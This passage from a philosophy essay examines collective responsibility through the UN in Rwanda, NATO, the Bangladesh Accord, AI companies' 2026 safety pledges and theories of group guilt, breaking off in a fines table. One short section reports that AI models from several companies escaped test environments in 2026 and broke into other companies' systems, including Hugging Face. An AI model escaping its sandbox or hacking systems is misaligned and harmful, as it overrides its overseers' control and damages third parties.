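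This view is attractive because it blames the governments that cast the vetoes rather than the organisation they have blocked. It applies to many cases. According to *Challenges in Implementing the Responsibility to Protect*, the Council has very rarely been able to agree on how to respond to mass atrocities. Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations*, describes how even modest proposals for reform meet resistance from the entrenched permanent members.

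But it seems better to say that the UN remains an agent during a vote on Syria, though one that cannot take this particular action. Otherwise it would, oddly, stop being an agent during the vote and become one again the next morning to discuss Sudan. A company whose charter gives one shareholder a veto is still a company when she uses it. Erskine does accept that moral agents cannot always exercise their agency.

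An organisation that cannot send troops may still have other duties to the victims. The Secretary-General can publish evidence, and since 1950 the General Assembly has claimed the power to recommend collective action, including force, when a veto blocks the Security Council. If a veto ended the UN's agency, nobody could blame the UN for neglecting these options.

### Whether Erskine has moved towards Collins

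In 2014 Erskine counted consensus-building as informal decision-making, but she also said that NATO and the Arab League were "perhaps" agents, because they were permanent and had councils with formal procedures. Having an established procedure counted in their favour, however many votes it required.

In her 2020 article she objects to the veto because it replaces majority voting with unanimity. By that reasoning, the Arab League's original rule always has the defect that the UN has only occasionally, so the "perhaps" of 2014 now seems too favorable to the League. The argument has also moved away from Collins, who had accepted bargaining as a sufficient procedure in *Ethics & International Affairs*.

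The point about abstention supports the opposite conclusion. If the UN can act while a permanent member abstains, NATO can presumably act while Greece does. This brings her view closer to Collins's. They still disagree about open refusal, which a group that decides by consensus can never override.

As with the Syria coalition, this casts more doubt on the group's lasting duties than on its blame for what it has already done. NATO's standing council approved the bombing of Yugoslavia and its military command ran the campaign, so NATO can fairly be blamed for the bombs that hit the wrong targets. The governments that could have stopped the campaign and chose not to can be blamed too.

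### Brown's doubt about acting for everyone

Chris Brown, a British theorist of international relations, raised a different difficulty in Brown (2001), *Moral Agency and International Society*. Unlike a club, which has a committee that can act for its members, international society, which states form by accepting common rules, has no body with the legal right to act for it. Some writers give the Security Council this role, but Brown thinks the UN embodies international society too weakly. He is more interested in the possibility that groups of states authorise themselves to act for it. He argues that NATO could claim, with some plausibility, to represent the wider society over Kosovo in 1999 because its members shared certain democratic values, while the coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 was too diverse to do more than restore the status quo.

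Shared values probably make a group more decisive, but they don't give it authority over outsiders. Even if the three largest valve makers thought alike about safety, they could not make commitments for twenty small firms that had never joined them.

Kovras reports that Brown also argues that the permanent members may put their national interests first, and that they can use the veto to make the Council's decision procedure disappear. This is a better objection to treating the Council as a representative of humanity than to treating it as an agent, since shareholders also vote for their own interests and companies still make decisions. Brown's argument suggests that the UN should not be blamed for everything "the international community" failed to do, but the UN can still be to blame for what it did itself, as it was in Rwanda.

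### Rwanda, 1994

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda directed the killing of about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A UN peacekeeping force, UNAMIR, was in the country throughout. The fullest account of UNAMIR's failure is the United Nations' *Report of the independent inquiry* (1999), which three outsiders wrote at the request of the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. Annan had run the UN's peacekeeping department during the genocide, and the inquiry's members criticised it by name.

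UNAMIR's commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had led the mission that planned the force. That mission estimated that the job needed 4,500 troops, but officials in New York thought the Security Council would never agree to so many. The United States had suggested a symbolic force of 100, and France thought 1,000 would do. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked for 2,548. The Council then dropped a proposal that the force help recover illegal weapons. It allowed UNAMIR only to contribute to the security of Kigali, the capital, within a weapons-secure area "established by the parties".

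In January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who trained a Hutu militia. The man had been ordered to register every Tutsi in Kigali and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 in twenty minutes. The militia also planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Dallaire planned to act within 36 hours, including by raiding an arms cache. The peacekeeping department replied that this went beyond UNAMIR's mandate and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose own party had links to the militia.

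On 6 April somebody shot down the Rwandan president's plane, and the killing began within hours. UNAMIR had about 2,500 troops, with orders not to fire unless fired upon. It had asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and had five that worked. Most of its units had only enough drinking water for a day or two. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium decided to withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force, and lobbied for the others to leave too. On 11 April the Belgian troops at a school in Kigali left behind about 2,000 people who had sheltered there, and the soldiers and militia waiting outside massacred many of them.

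The United Nations inquiry thought that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop the massacres or at least limit them, but UNAMIR's troops could not. Its Belgian troops were taking orders from a separate force that Belgium had sent to evacuate its citizens, and its Bangladeshi troops stopped responding to headquarters. The peacekeepers who stayed did save people. According to one of UNAMIR's own lists, it moved 3,904 displaced people during three and a half weeks of fighting in Kigali.

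On 21 April the Council voted to cut the force to about 270. On 17 May it reversed itself and authorised an increase to 5,500 troops. By 25 July, after the genocide had ended, UNAMIR had 550 troops.

No permanent member used its veto, and the vote of 21 April to cut the force was unanimous. So even on Erskine's account the UN was an agent when it made the cut, and the Council cannot excuse itself by saying that its procedure had broken down. Nigeria preferred reinforcement but voted for the cut because it thought the political will was lacking. It could have voted no, though it could not have stopped the cut alone. The United States was in a stronger position because a permanent member can get much of the effect of a veto by announcing in advance what it will accept, and the United States had begun by saying that it would accept only withdrawal.

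### How the inquiry divided the blame

The inquiry called the disaster a failure of the UN system as a whole, but then went through the parts.

| Party | Main faults |
|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Asked for a smaller force than the planners wanted; did too little to argue for reinforcement; was away from New York for much of the genocide |
| Secretariat | Did not tell the Council about Dallaire's cable or follow it up properly; analysed the situation badly; left the force short of supplies |
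| Security Council | Narrowed the mandate; pressed for savings; cut the force; was slow to recognise a genocide |
| UNAMIR | Had confused command; in some cases its guards did not resist when killers came for the politicians they were protecting |
| Member states | Pressed for a small force; sent ill-equipped troops, withdrew them or sent none |

The inquiry criticised officials for never telling the Council that the mandate was too weak. It did not criticise them for forbidding the raid on the arms cache, since the Council had deliberately weakened the mandate. Nobody asked the Council to send 4,500 troops, so it never refused. The officials could say that they were being realistic about the Council, and several Council members complained afterwards that the officials had given them poor analysis. Each side's conduct partly excused the other's, which is one reason to blame the organisation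 as well as its parts.

Another reason is that a warning was not passed on. In August 1993 the UN published a report by one of its own human rights experts that raised the possibility of genocide in Rwanda. Dallaire's planning mission visited the country later that month without knowing about the report. He told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered the number of troops if he had known. The inquiry blamed the offices involved, chiefly those for human rights and peacekeeping. A strict individualist can answer that somebody in one of those offices should have passed the report on. But if that was nobody's job, the case comes close to what Feinberg describes, a fault that lies in the group but in no particular member.

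None of this clears the governments of blame. *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002), a review of three books, finds the books' case against the UN fairly convincing and their case against the most powerful states devastating. The inquiry thought that both the UN and the member states concerned owed Rwandans an apology, and it left the killers' own responsibility to the courts.

### Adelman's test

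The philosopher Howard Adelman used the case to test a slightly modified version of Erskine's theory. He reviewed the extensive literature on the UN's role before 6 April and classified the failures as ones of communication, deliberation, decision-making or implementation. He concluded that the literature fitted the theory.

This shows that the theory can organise a complicated case. For example, the cable that never reached the Council was a failure of communication, and the missing vehicles were a failure of implementation. The theory's fit with the case is weaker evidence that the UN is an agent, because historians who assumed it was one would have written accounts that fitted the theory anyway.

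Kovras reports that Adelman also required the institution to have a mandate to take responsibility. The UN meets this condition because its members have charged it with keeping the peace. The condition makes sense for a duty to rescue strangers, since there has to be some reason why this body in particular should act. But it would be a bad general rule for consortia. If A, B and C write a charter that says nothing about recalls, their committee should still bear some blame for a valve it approved.

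### The same rules in a consortium

Suppose the valve committee decides by majority, and B and C outvote A to set a two-year interval. The committee made this decision over A's opposition, and the committee can be blamed for it. A still has to look after its own customers as far as the rules allow.

Now suppose C owns the only testing laboratory and agreed to join only if it could veto any recall. If C blocks a recall that A and B want, most of the blame is C's. A and B share some of it because they signed a charter that gave C this power, though a committee without C might have been worse. They also still have duties, as the UN does after a veto, because they can warn the public without a recall.

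Under consensus, a firm that thinks the interval is too long but says nothing has helped to set it. Keeping its own valves out of the scheme, as Greece kept its aircraft out of Yugoslavia, would reduce its blame but not remove it. Under strict unanimity, every firm has approved everything the committee adopts, so blaming the committee adds little to blaming the firms, except after a compromise like the choice of General Texas. If the chief executives only meet for dinner once a year and issue a statement, they don't form a committee, so only the firms can be blamed.

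The minutes will not always show where a decision went wrong. If the committee's engineers never propose a one-year interval because they expect B to reject it, nobody votes against it, and B can truthfully say it never refused. To find out what happened, an investigator would have to ask the engineers for their first draft.

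## Whether industry pledges create a group that can be blamed

Outsiders can usually tell what sort of group an industry agreement has created by asking whether the others can outvote a member, whether a member can leave whenever it likes, whether anyone speaks and acts for the group, and who answers for a broken pledge. The tests that French and Erskine propose depend mostly on voting and on having someone to act for the group. Gilbert's test depends on whether members can leave, since she holds that no party can cancel a joint commitment alone. Who answers for a broken pledge is mainly evidence of whom the parties expected people to blame.

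### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank in the building sent its staff home, but factory managers ordered their workers back in. Some of these factories made clothes for European and North American brands. Auditors had checked working conditions at some of the factories, but not whether the building was sound.

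The brands had been in much the same position as valve makers who never meet. Many of them shared suppliers. A brand that bought a tenth of a factory's output could hardly make the owner strengthen the columns, but several brands together could.

In May 2013 a group of brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the scheme covered about 1,600 factories. Gap refused to sign because it feared legal liability in American courts. Gap and Walmart helped set up a rival scheme that unions did not sign.

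A steering committee ran the Accord, with up to three seats for companies, up to three for unions, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The committee decided by majority when it could not reach consensus, so a brand could be outvoted, and most of the 200 brands had no seat. The committee also appointed a safety inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory. When the inspector found a hazard, the brands that used the factory had to make its owner repair it by a fixed date. If the owner would not cooperate, they had to stop buying from him, even if they thought the factory was safe enough.

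The Accord's ability to do this, which coalitions of the willing lack, is the main reason to treat it as an organisation. It was also a legal entity, a Dutch foundation, with offices and engineers, and it published its inspection reports under its own name. Like Alyeska, it would have survived the departure of any one member.

Companies signed up to the Bangladesh Accord for five years. A successor agreement began in 2018, and each company chose again whether to join. In 2020 a new council in Bangladesh, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions, took over the inspections. Anyone who found in 2021 that an inspector had made a mistake in 2016 would have had to decide whether to complain to the council, which had the files, or to the companies and unions that had been in charge at the time.

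### Two arbitrations and a boiler

A party to the Accord with a complaint against another party could take it to the steering committee, which had 21 days to settle it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, and national courts could enforce the arbitrators' award. In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands, whose names remain confidential. The unions alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs.

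The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases. In September 2017 the arbitrators rejected the brands' objection that the claims were inadmissible, and both brands settled within a few months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million. The unions announced that $2 million would go towards repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to their own fund for supply chain workers. The terms of the other settlement are secret. Because both cases settled, the arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken its promise.

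The settlements are still good evidence that the promises had force, since companies seldom pay millions over a mere public statement. They also cast further doubt on Gilbert's claim that one party's breach releases all the others, since two late brands would hardly have freed the other 200 from their promises.

However, arbitration could deal only with members that broke their promises, not with a failure by the group itself. On 3 July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory near Dhaka that the Accord covered, and killed more than ten people. The Accord's engineers checked factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards, but boilers were outside their programme, and a government office was supposed to license them. No brand had broken a promise, so the unions had nobody to take to arbitration. The workers' families could not have started a case anyway, because they were not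 parties to the Accord.

The factory's owner and the government office are most to blame. But the signatories had decided what the inspections would cover, and the steering committee could have added boilers, as the Accord later did. If its staff knew that boilers in garment factories were dangerous and badly regulated, the Accord deserves some of the blame as a group. The unions would then share that blame, since they had as many seats on the committee as the companies.

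### Six AI companies and one page

Developers of artificial intelligence have signed several safety pledges, and the best known is much looser than the Accord. On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page document with President Donald Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out four undertakings. Each company is to:

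1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, especially where they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
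4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and making sure that problems are put right.

A company can meet all four commitments without speaking to the other five signatories. There is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and each company has its own board committee. The Joint Commitment is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). It has no provisions on voting, leaving or a spokesperson, so the other companies have no way to outvote Meta.

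The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to a denial that the six are responsible for anything together. Their declaration doesn't settle whether they share responsibility, just as the valve makers could not escape blame by writing into their charter that the committee is never at fault. But it is good evidence of which responsibilities they meant to accept.

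### Whether the Joint Commitment is a joint commitment

The document's title uses Gilbert's phrase, but that proves nothing because companies can choose any title, so the wording of the pledge matters more. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "Each" suggests six parallel promises, like three valve makers separately reporting that they inspect every two years.

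On the other hand, the six signed one text at one public event and wrote "we believe" in it. Gilbert would probably say that this commits them to believing as a body that the controls matter. She might also say that it commits them as a body to each company having such controls, since people can jointly commit to a set of individual tasks, as Mike and Jane did with the dog. As with the valve makers, the others' reaction when one company backs out would be better evidence than the wording. If Google dropped its outside auditor and Anthropic complained that Google had no right to do so without asking, that would suggest a joint commitment.

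One clause differs from the others because no company can fulfil it alone. The companies promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which could matter more than the four undertakings, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. If five companies turned up and xAI never did, the five would have a complaint against xAI in particular. If nobody ever called a meeting, all six would have broken the promise together.

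Competition law may explain why the rest of the text treats the companies as so separate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for a narrow waiver to let AI companies discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary. The Center for AI Safety also reports a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of unlawfully agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. A company facing that accusation has a strong reason to describe itself as acting alone, so its description is weak evidence about whether the companies decided anything together.

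Collins's test gives a different result because it concerns how the companies arrived at the text. If the six negotiated a single text, and some wanted a common auditor but gave it up to get the others' signatures, then the group chose a pledge without one. If the danger was foreseeable, people harmed by a model that a weak auditor had passed could blame the group for that choice. If White House staff wrote the pledge and the six executives only signed it, the group hardly made a decision.

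### Who answers for a broken AI pledge

Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how anyone would deal with a breach. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, likes the document and suggests that the FTC might punish companies that break their promises, because the promises are public. The institute adds that nobody has said what the penalties would be, who would judge whether a company's controls are "robust", or what happens to a new company that never signed.

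Like the Bangladesh arbitrations, an FTC case would be against one company for its own broken promise. But the unions could start a case themselves under the Accord, whereas nobody has that right under the Joint Commitment. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the pact was "no substitute for hard law". Congress had not passed such a law by late November 2026, when Tam, in *United States*, described several pending bills that would make audits or incident reports compulsory.

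Seven of the companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Joe Biden's White House in July 2023, and Fortune (2023) noted then that these also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Amazon and Microsoft were among the seven, but Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the September 2026 meeting and did not sign. On Erskine's first criterion, the group therefore has as little identity of its own as a coalition of the willing.

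### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

Some AI companies do have a standing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers* (2023) reported its launch in July of that year. The Forum has an executive director, staff, and a board drawn from its member firms. It publishes in its own name and gives members a channel for sharing information about threats. Other companies have joined since. In July 2026 TechCentral, a South African news site, called xAI the only major frontier developer outside it.

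The Forum can therefore speak as a body, and it persists while its membership changes. But there is no public case of it stopping a member from releasing a model or punishing one for doing so, and a company that dislikes its advice can ignore it or leave. This gives it a narrow remit. People could reasonably blame the Forum if its staff published a testing method that they knew to be unsound, but if a member released a dangerous model against the Forum's advice, the fault would be the member's.

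Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning something stronger than pledges. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States.

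OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed sources who said the three were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

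In late September 2026 the body was still a plan with a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It was meant to set rules for testing models before release, reporting accidents and certifying auditors. The planners had candidates for chief executive but had not decided who could join or whether the body would run tests itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

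Although nobody can blame a body that does not exist yet, as Erskine says of coalitions that have not formed, its designers can already be blamed for its design. Hassabis's version differs from the reported one in two ways that would matter after a failure.

Independent experts with a majority could reach a decision that every company opposed. That would satisfy Erskine's second criterion more fully than the Bangladesh Accord did, since the Accord's companies had as many seats as the unions. The September reports do not show whether the three companies have kept the expert majority.

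The government's role affects whether a company can leave. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and brokers fear this because American law requires most of them to belong. An AI company that resigned from a purely private authority would lose some prestige but keep its customers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American telecoms regulator, similarly said in TechCentral that without penalties, a voluntary scheme produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". A group can still be negligent in what it suggests, but when a company ignores a good suggestion, most of the blame falls on that company.

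A strong industry body also carries a danger. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If three companies used the body to write rules that kept smaller rivals out, the body would be an agent, and one could blame it for that.

### Whether the 2026 testing incidents were one failure

In 2026, models from several AI companies got out of their test environments, and some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's broke into other companies' systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models.

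These look like several failures. Any mistakes Anthropic made in its own tests did no harm to Hugging Face, so by Feinberg's test Anthropic was not at fault for that attack. The companies may well have had the same fault, as Feinberg's partygoers did, but it led to separate harms with separate culprits. Even if two of the companies had hired the same outside tester, and it had left the same gap in both sets of tests, that would not make them a group, any more than buying the same faulty alloy would make a group of two valve makers. The tester would be to blame in both cases, and each company would be to blame for not checking the tester's work.

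The case would be closer to one shared failure if one company had found the gap and said nothing, and another company's model had then used it. The companies could not claim they had no way to warn one another, since the Frontier Model Forum had existed for three years. The Joint Commitment has no bearing on the July attack because nobody had signed it by then.

### What each agreement amounts to

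| Agreement | Can the others outvote a member? | Can a member leave at will? | Who acts for the group? | Who answers for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | No, for five years | Steering committee, inspectors | The brand, before arbitrators |
| Joint Commitment | No | Nothing prevents it | Nobody | Perhaps the company, if a regulator acts |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not over its own models | Yes | Director and staff | No public procedure |
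| Planned standards body | Undecided | Undecided | A chief executive, not yet chosen | Undecided |

The most demanding theory holds that only organised bodies can be blamed. The Bangladesh Accord meets that standard, and so meets Collins's and Gilbert's too. The Forum meets it within its small remit, but the Joint Commitment clearly does not. On Gilbert's account, the six companies are bound together at least by the promise to meet, and perhaps by more. On Collins's account, whether they can be blamed as a group depends on how they negotiated. Otherwise the sceptics are right about the Joint Commitment, and a broken undertaking is the fault of the company that broke it. The planned authority could resemble either the Accord or the Forum, depending on its charter.

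The remaining theory, that firms can share duties without forming an agent, does not require an agreement. It fits the Dumfries House Principles better than it fits the earlier Joint Commitment. King Charles III launched the principles in December 2026, having drawn them up with technology companies. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), they include the statement that developers of AI and the businesses that deploy it "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This is shared rather than collective responsibility, and it creates no body that could answer for the whole.

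Even a pledge that creates no group can make its signatories easier to blame. The six companies declared that their controls and audits were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If one of them skips the audits and its model injures somebody, it will have trouble arguing that it did not know the audits mattered. The other five will not be to blame merely because they signed the same pledge, but if they knew about the skipped audits, they will find it harder to explain why they said nothing.

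## What blaming or punishing a group can achieve

When a committee approves a dangerous valve, people injured by the valve are usually angry with the committee as well as its delegates. Between two people, the obvious purpose of such anger is to make the culprit see what he did and feel bad about it. A committee may be unable to feel anything, and several philosophers infer from this that such anger at a committee serves no purpose, even if the committee did wrong.

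Shoemaker (2019) argues in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* that corporations can act in blameworthy ways but lack the capacities for being angrily blamed, which he calls a paradox. According to *The Ethics of Blaming and Praising Group Agents*, a University of Vienna research proposal, he reasons that angry blame demands remorse, which nobody can sensibly demand of something that cannot feel it. He does allow that corporations can be answerable for what they do. Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School goes further, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*. She holds that blame makes sense only for those who can feel guilt, so corporations are not blameworthy at all, though she denies that this gives them a "blank check" for wrongdoing.

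What blaming a group can achieve depends on what blame is. For the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that their conduct has damaged your relationship with them, and to treat them differently as a result. *Corporate Moral Credit* extends this idea to companies, whose bad motives can be a reason to withdraw trust. A factory that stops relying on the valve committee's approval has blamed the committee in Scanlon's sense, whatever the committee feels. The philosopher Angela Smith thinks that blame is a protest against the message in a wrongful act, such as the message that workers who stand near valves don't matter. Such a protest can be worthwhile even if only bystanders take it in. So the objection about feelings applies only to blame that demands remorse. But many victims want remorse, and some philosophers have tried to show that a group can provide it.

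### Guilt without feelings

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, describe a fictional chemical manufacturer called Acme, whose positions, goals and plans function as beliefs, desires and intentions do in a person. Acme's directors are supposed to reason from its commitments, not their own. The board might therefore vote to drop Acme's environmental goal because it conflicts with profit, and this would change Acme's attitude even if every director cared about the environment.

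They treat guilt the same way, listing what it involves and asking how much of that an organisation could have. The right-hand column below applies their list to the valve committee.

| Part of guilt | What it might look like in the valve committee |
|---|---|
| Believing that one is to blame, through ill will or lack of regard | A recorded finding that it took too little care of people near the valves |
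| Attending to the fault | The burst stays on the agenda |
| Sadness and regret | Discussion keeps returning to the harm, and the committee stops defending itself |
| Readiness to accept harsh treatment and to compensate | It puts up with public criticism and pays willingly |
| Readiness to change, and to show it | It shortens the interval and publishes its reasons |
| Responding directly, at least in part, and not just as a tactic | It would do all this even if nobody threatened to sue |

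The list leaves out what guilt feels like. Björnsson and Hess think the feeling has no further role if an organisation can do everything on the list. They claim only that if a corporation can have its own beliefs and desires in this functional sense, it can have guilt in the same sense. They accept that some readers will conclude instead that something must be wrong with the functional approach.

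The last row is the hardest to check from outside, because a tactical apology and a sincere one can have the same wording. *Corporate Sincerity* suggests that a company's statement is sincere if the company means it to express certain values and is guided by those values in practice. A committee that says it puts safety first would pass this test if it then shortened the interval at a cost in sales, but not if it left the interval alone.

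Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, thinks this kind of account is too mechanical. Björnsson and Hess discuss a company that unknowingly pollutes the river beside its factory and then acts quickly in response. Hormio replies that if the apology and compensation simply follow from an earlier decision to look green, and no member feels any guilt on the company's behalf, the company has admitted only to causing the pollution. She compares such a response to a robot dealing with workplace bullying. She also points out that procedures cannot cover every wrong in advance, since somebody has to recognise a new form of bullying as bullying before any rule applies.

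Her point about new wrongs is strong, but it shows only that an organisation needs members who can be moved by moral reasons. Björnsson and Hess can accept this, because they expect a corporation to rely on human judgement throughout.

### Guilt through the members

Collins has changed her mind about whether an organisation can feel guilt. According to *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* (de Haan, 2023), she held in 2018 that an organisation cannot feel emotions itself, though it can have a duty to encourage the right ones in its members. In 2023 she argued that an organisation can feel guilt through members who feel it in their role. If A's safety chief feels guilty about a parking ticket, the guilt is hers alone. If she feels guilty, as safety chief, about what A did to an injured worker, then on this view A feels guilty too.

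A sceptic will ask why the second feeling isn't also hers alone. LeBar (2019), commenting on Björnsson and Hess, notes that anyone who counts a corporation as a full moral agent has to show that the corporation itself has the relevant capacities, not just the people in it. Collins answers by treating members as parts of the organisation, so that what happens in them can happen in it, as a pain in someone's foot is that person's pain. This is more convincing for some members than others. If one junior clerk feels terrible while the board doesn't care, it sounds false to say that the company feels guilty.

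The proposal also fits companies better than consortia. Alyeska had its own staff, who could feel guilty as Alyeska's people. The valve committee has only delegates, who work for A, B and C. If B's delegate feels guilty after the burst, she may well feel guilty on behalf of B rather than the committee.

### Hormio's moral actors

Hormio avoids the problem by separating blame from moral agency. She defines a moral agent as something that can grasp new moral considerations and be moved by them, and she doesn't think organisations qualify. But she thinks they can be "moral actors", which hold and express moral positions of their own, and that this is enough to make them appropriate targets of blame.

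Her example is Atlantis, an imaginary online retailer that pays low wages and whose warehouses ruin workers' backs. It breaks no law, though it lobbies for weak ones. Perhaps each director gets to pick two areas for investment, and too few pick health and safety. The directors may all care about the workers, but Atlantis has still expressed the position that their health is not a priority, and protesters in its car park are right to object to that position as Atlantis's own.

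Atlantis and a message written on a stone can both display a moral position, but Atlantis can also respond to arguments, because its members can, and change its ways. Hormio therefore rejects the idea that organisations deserve only partial blame, as people with severe mental disorders may.

Hormio denies that a group's position is the sum of its members' positions, though she may seem close to an individualist because she bases the group's responsiveness on its members. Her dispute with writers such as Björnsson and Hess is partly about the term "moral agent", and she grants that many of them may accept what she says. Her account makes it easier for outsiders to judge a group's position, because they can look at what the group repeatedly does or neglects. If the valve committee files crack reports unread for five years, it has taken a position on the people who work near valves, even if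 its charter mentions safety.

### Whether the group can answer

Esade's *The blame game* summarises research by Rita Mota and Alan Morrison, who work on business ethics. In their account, an organisation is a moral agent if people can form attitudes such as blame towards it, if expressing those attitudes to it can start a dialogue, and if it can recognise other people's moral authority and respond appropriately. It can lose this status if a chief executive becomes so dominant that outsiders blame him instead of the company, and he controls everything it tells them, because they can then no longer talk to the organisation itself.

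They also give a procedure for tracing blame. If a group acted but is not a moral agent, blame passes to an organisation that owns or controls it, or to the people if there is no such organisation. This works well for a subsidiary with one parent but is awkward for a consortium, because none of A, B and C controls the committee alone. Read strictly, the procedure would blame the delegates and skip the firms, so for consortia it needs an extra step that treats the owners together as the controller.

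More worryingly, this account implies that a secret society is not a moral agent, because nobody outside can address it. If three manufacturers secretly agreed to suppress crack reports, most people would think the secrecy made things worse. The account may correctly describe whom people can talk to, but it would be odd if a group became less blameworthy by making itself impossible to reach.

### Groups that disable themselves

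De Haan takes up this problem in general. Organisations are easier to alter than people, so a group could remove its own ability to respond to moral reasons and then claim that nobody can blame it, as nobody blames a sleepwalker. He describes three ways to do this:

- The group can keep moral questions off its agenda, the restriction that Pettit thought a serious design fault.
- It can reorganise so that evidence of harm never reaches the people who decide.
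- It can send moral questions to a unit with no power. An intelligence agency, for example, might set up a privacy office that cannot influence what the agency does.

A greedy culture does not by itself make a group unable to act differently. A law firm that never settles a case is still able to settle. If an investment firm fires anyone who raises a moral objection, its members can still raise one, and their colleagues could choose to listen.

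De Haan compares a group that has lost its moral faculties to a man who hypnotises himself into robbing a bank and shoots a teller during the robbery. There is no point reasoning with him while he is hypnotised. Once the hypnosis ends, people can rightly blame him for both crimes, even though he never planned the killing, because he hypnotised himself. A group likewise has a duty to keep its moral faculties working. If it lets them lapse through a careless reorganisation, it may be less to blame than if it did so on purpose, but it still has to answer for the same acts. A group's condition is also never permanent, because its members or outsiders can always rewrite its rules.

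On this account a group can answer for what it did only after it recovers, so victims must wait for a reform that the group may not want and that someone else may have to force. The wait matters less with a consortium, because the member firms usually wrote its rules. If A, B and C set up a committee that could discuss only metal fatigue from the start, de Haan would hold them responsible as its designers.

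### Whether a consortium can escape by disbanding

De Haan's reassurance depends on the group continuing to exist, and A, B and C could dissolve the committee a week after the burst. He discusses a similar worry, that the designers of an amoral group may have died, and is not troubled by it because individual wrongdoers also die. But individuals seldom die to avoid blame, whereas the firms could dissolve the committee for that reason.

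If Tuomela is right that members can stay collectively responsible after their group breaks up, disbanding doesn't clear the firms. But it removes the body that could hand over its files or change its practices. If the firms dissolved the committee to avoid questions, they have done a further wrong together, similar to shredding documents. If they set up a new committee the next month with the same delegates, files and interval, the public can reasonably treat it as the old one under another name.

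Firms benefit most from disbanding their group in cases like that of Pettit's workers, where the procedure went wrong and no member was much at fault. If only the group is to blame, disbanding it may leave nobody to answer for the harm. A consortium agreement could reduce this problem by requiring a successor to keep the records and answer complaints.

### Who bears the cost of each punishment

According to *Corporations Under Criminal Law* (2022), the US Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that a corporation can be criminally responsible, but sceptics still object, much as Velasquez does, that it cannot have the intentions that most crimes require. Even if the sceptics are wrong, a group's penalty still falls on its members, who, as Feinberg warns, may differ in fault.

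Suppose a court fines the valve committee 30 million, and its members pay in proportion to their valve sales.

| Firm | Conduct | Share of sales | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Argued for yearly inspections and lost the vote | 50% | 15 million |
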